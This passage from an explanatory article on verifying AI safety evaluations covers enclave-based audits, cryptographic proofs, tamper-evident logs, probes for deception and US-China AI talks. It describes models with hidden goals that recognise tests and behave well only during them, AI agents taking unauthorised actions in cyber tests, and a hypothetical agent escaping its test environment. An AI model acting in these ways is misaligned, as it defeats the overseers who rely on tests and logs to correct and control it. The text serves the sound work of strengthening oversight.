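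A company might also hide its failures. Schnabl and colleagues don't try to protect against attacks that block communication, so whoever controls the network could stop a bad result from reaching the log. A company could audit 20 versions of a model and let only the best score reach the log. If companies had to announce every audit in advance, missing results would be visible, but someone would have to enforce that rule.

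### The chip maker and the cost

Everyone has to trust the company that makes the hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. Someone who stole the signing key or found a flaw in the chip could forge results. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. The signed record identifies the enclave's software, so users can reject versions with known flaws.

Trusting the hardware maker is a particular problem between China and the United States. A Chinese developer may not want to load its model weights onto an American company's hardware, and a foreign customer may not believe a signature from a Chinese chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each side can rely on the signature it trusts. A score signed by both an American and a Chinese chip would be hard to dispute. But each additional maker increases the risk of a leak, since one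 broken enclave is enough to expose the model or the test questions.

The team built a prototype with a small model, Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Graphics chip, no enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | Ordinary processor, enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) | $0.12 | $2.61 | $5.80 |
| Tokens per second | 202 | 2.04 | 1.84 |
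| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 58.9 percent | 52.6 percent | 51.4 percent |
| Toxic answers | 2.6 percent | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent |

The enclave itself only doubled the cost. Most of the increase came from using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in enclaves could bring the total down to about five times the normal cost, which a developer could easily afford for an occasional audit.

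Size is a harder limit because in 2025, according to the same paper, an enclave couldn't extend over several graphics chips. DeepSeek R1's 671 billion parameters would take up about 336 gigabytes even at four bits each, while Nvidia's H100, a graphics chip that supports enclaves, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The paper's solution is to audit a compressed copy after an enclave has signed a record that the copy came from the full model. The verified result would then apply to a slightly different model from the one customers use. Compression hardly changed the rate of toxic answers in the prototype, but it may have a larger effect on a skill such as writing malware.

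### Cryptographic proofs and tamper-evident logs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker. The developer runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that a given answer came from a model with a particular fingerprint. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the weights. Researchers are also working on proofs about training that might eventually show what data went into a model.

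These proofs are still too slow for large tests. Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the test, proving the result of a one-hour test would take about six weeks.

A tamper-evident log is much cheaper. Each entry typically includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who has kept a recent fingerprint can tell if someone later changes an older entry. A developer could log every test result, or everything an AI agent does. Someone outside the company has to keep the fingerprints, or the company could rewrite the whole log without being caught.

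A log can't correct false information, though. Officials in Xi'an stuffed yarn into air-quality detectors, and even a perfect log would have preserved the false readings. A log also can't reveal an incident that nobody recorded.

### Can tests of behaviour support the claims?

Even an honest test may be the wrong kind of evidence for a safety claim. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that laws and official frameworks increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape human control and has only limited dangerous abilities. Developers and evaluators mostly respond with tests of the model's behaviour, which Seth and Sankarapu believe can't establish any of these things.

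A model with a hidden goal could recognise tests and behave well during them. If it gave the same answers to 1,000 test questions as a model with no hidden goal, nobody could use those answers to tell the two models apart, and another 1,000 questions of the same kind wouldn't help.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't repeat the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. An attestable audit would help with the first weakness but not the second, because it would give both imaginary models the same genuine, signed pass.

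Seth and Sankarapu also compared the access that 21 laws, frameworks and similar documents seem to assume with the access that outside evaluators usually get. They looked most closely at seven, including the EU's AI Act and Singapore's AI Verify. For each of the seven, there were claims that evaluators did not have enough access to check. The ratings involve judgement, but Seth and Sankarapu report that the overall result holds under reasonable changes to the disputed ones.

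One proposed remedy is to examine the model's internal activity as well. A linear probe, for example, is a simple statistical tool that looks for patterns in that activity. In one experiment, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, rare deception would be hard to find. If 100 of a model's 100,000 answers were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 of them would also flag 999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven would be right. The probe would still save work, since people could review about 1,100 answers instead of 100,000.

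The argument that tests cannot verify safety is convincing for hidden goals, especially now that models often recognise tests, but weaker for dangerous abilities. Someone with the weights can retrain a model to bring out skills it may be hiding, and if none appear, a hidden skill is less likely, though still possible. Varied and realistic tests also provide some evidence about goals, because a deceptive model would have to recognise every one. Tests therefore can't prove that a model is safe, but "cannot verify" is too strong if it means they provide no evidence.

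Testers train probes on kinds of deception they already know about, so a clean result doesn't rule out other kinds. Seth and Sankarapu accept that research on the inner workings of models isn't mature enough to close the gap by itself.

Evaluators usually can't run probes on a model because developers don't give them the weights. This is less of a problem with many Chinese models, whose weights are public, than with American ones. A foreign laboratory could look for signs of deception in an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro more thoroughly than it could in most leading American models. For closed models, an auditor could in principle run the probes inside a secure enclave.

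### Proof before trust

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, wants to make this kind of verification a basis for cooperation between China and the United States. Dong's argument in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (August 2026) begins with the complaint that American institutions write most of the standards for judging American models, and that access to the most advanced ones seems to follow political alliances more than safety records. Dong also acknowledges that a Chinese safety pledge without outside verification gives Washington little reassurance.

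Dong thinks the two countries should start cooperating before they rebuild trust, the reverse of the order diplomats often recommend. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections to check what the other side was doing, even though they didn't trust each other. For AI, Dong proposes that third parties run repeatable tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release, and that tamper-evident records then show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Scientists from several countries would decide together what to test and what evidence to require.

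This argument is significant because Dong, a scholar at a leading Chinese university, accepts that promises from Chinese companies aren't enough. Dong also acknowledges that people will still argue about where to draw the red lines and where the test data come from. Models change quickly and may recognise tests, so a one-off certificate would be of little use.

The Cold War comparison is also weaker where verification needs the other side's permission. Satellites and seismometers worked without it, but inspectors had to be invited. Downloading an open-weight model doesn't require permission either. Testing a closed model, or one that a company uses only internally, is more like an inspection, which a government can refuse. China let American audit inspectors in only when its companies risked losing their American stock listings, and there is no comparable threat over AI testing.

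Dong's plan also requires some trust at the start. The two sides would have to agree on the hardware, the questions and who counts as a third party. If the Chinese third party were CAICT, outsiders could be confident that it had run the agreed test, but they would still have to trust the negotiators to have chosen a demanding one.

### Where the US-China talks stand

The first official talks between the United States and China on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes this to mismatched aims, because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Asia Society, by contrast, describes the American side as mostly diplomats and White House staff without the necessary technical capacity. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should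 control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The US and China resumed talks on AI after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in Concordia AI's newsletter, the agreement to hold a new dialogue was set to end a two-year freeze. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls.

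Trump and Xi approved the alert channel at a summit in Washington later that month. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed it. They also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) writes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Two months later, EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

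On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange would let each side learn from the other's methods, but not test the other's models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no joint tests or exchange of evaluators. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by late November neither side had explained how even the military agreement would work. The two presidents are due to meet next in mid-December,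 at the G20 summit in Miami.

Both governments would struggle to organise joint testing even if their leaders wanted it. Asia Society points out that CAISI has the most expertise in the US government but can't control model releases, and its agreements with developers are voluntary. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, is a network that doesn't test models. One member that does test them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025. China's foreign ministry can negotiate but can't direct the agencies that oversee AI.

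Secrecy is another obstacle. A June 2026 executive order created a classified American process for testing models' hacking abilities, and the government can't easily share classified test questions with Chinese testers. Asia Society thinks biological and nuclear misuse may be an easier place to start, because neither government wants those abilities to spread.

Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it. Some people in Washington see this as an attempt to get American technology. An enclave could help, since the Chinese testers would get a score without seeing the weights. But one side would have to put its model or its test questions on a computer that the other side might be able to tamper with.

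Some American experts doubt that AI talks with China can work at all. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing won't negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls will change that. Kimmel is less dismissive in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, but recalls that earlier talks turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Verification would matter even more in such a deal because the United States couldn't easily take the chips back.

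The most detailed recent proposal for joint work comes from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-hosted organisation. Its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for coordinated testing, verification and incident reporting. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the project with colleagues including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The report found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Its contributors include people from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, so some of the institutions that would face more checking helped to write it. The report does not represent any government's position.

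### What these tools leave to people

Signed results would mainly protect against an institute inventing or altering a score. They would do little to stop an institute from leaving out an awkward test or result, which is the more likely problem in China.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show why the choice of test questions matters. A signed record of how often the model refused openly malicious requests would have been accurate but misleading, because the model refused none of the hacking tasks that didn't mention a criminal purpose. Someone had to suspect that the model might behave differently on those tasks and be free to publish the result.

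People also have to notice things that no test was designed to detect. Dong mentions that in August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cyber tests. A signed score for hacking ability wouldn't have included them.

Suppose an engineer at a Chinese company sees an internal AI agent break out of its test environment, and the managers decide to keep quiet. The company's signed test results remain valid. A tamper-evident log may contain the whole episode, but only the company can read it. The new alert channel connects the Chinese and US governments, so it helps only if the Chinese government finds out and decides to tell the US. The engineer could tell a journalist, but no Chinese whistleblower law for AI would protect them.
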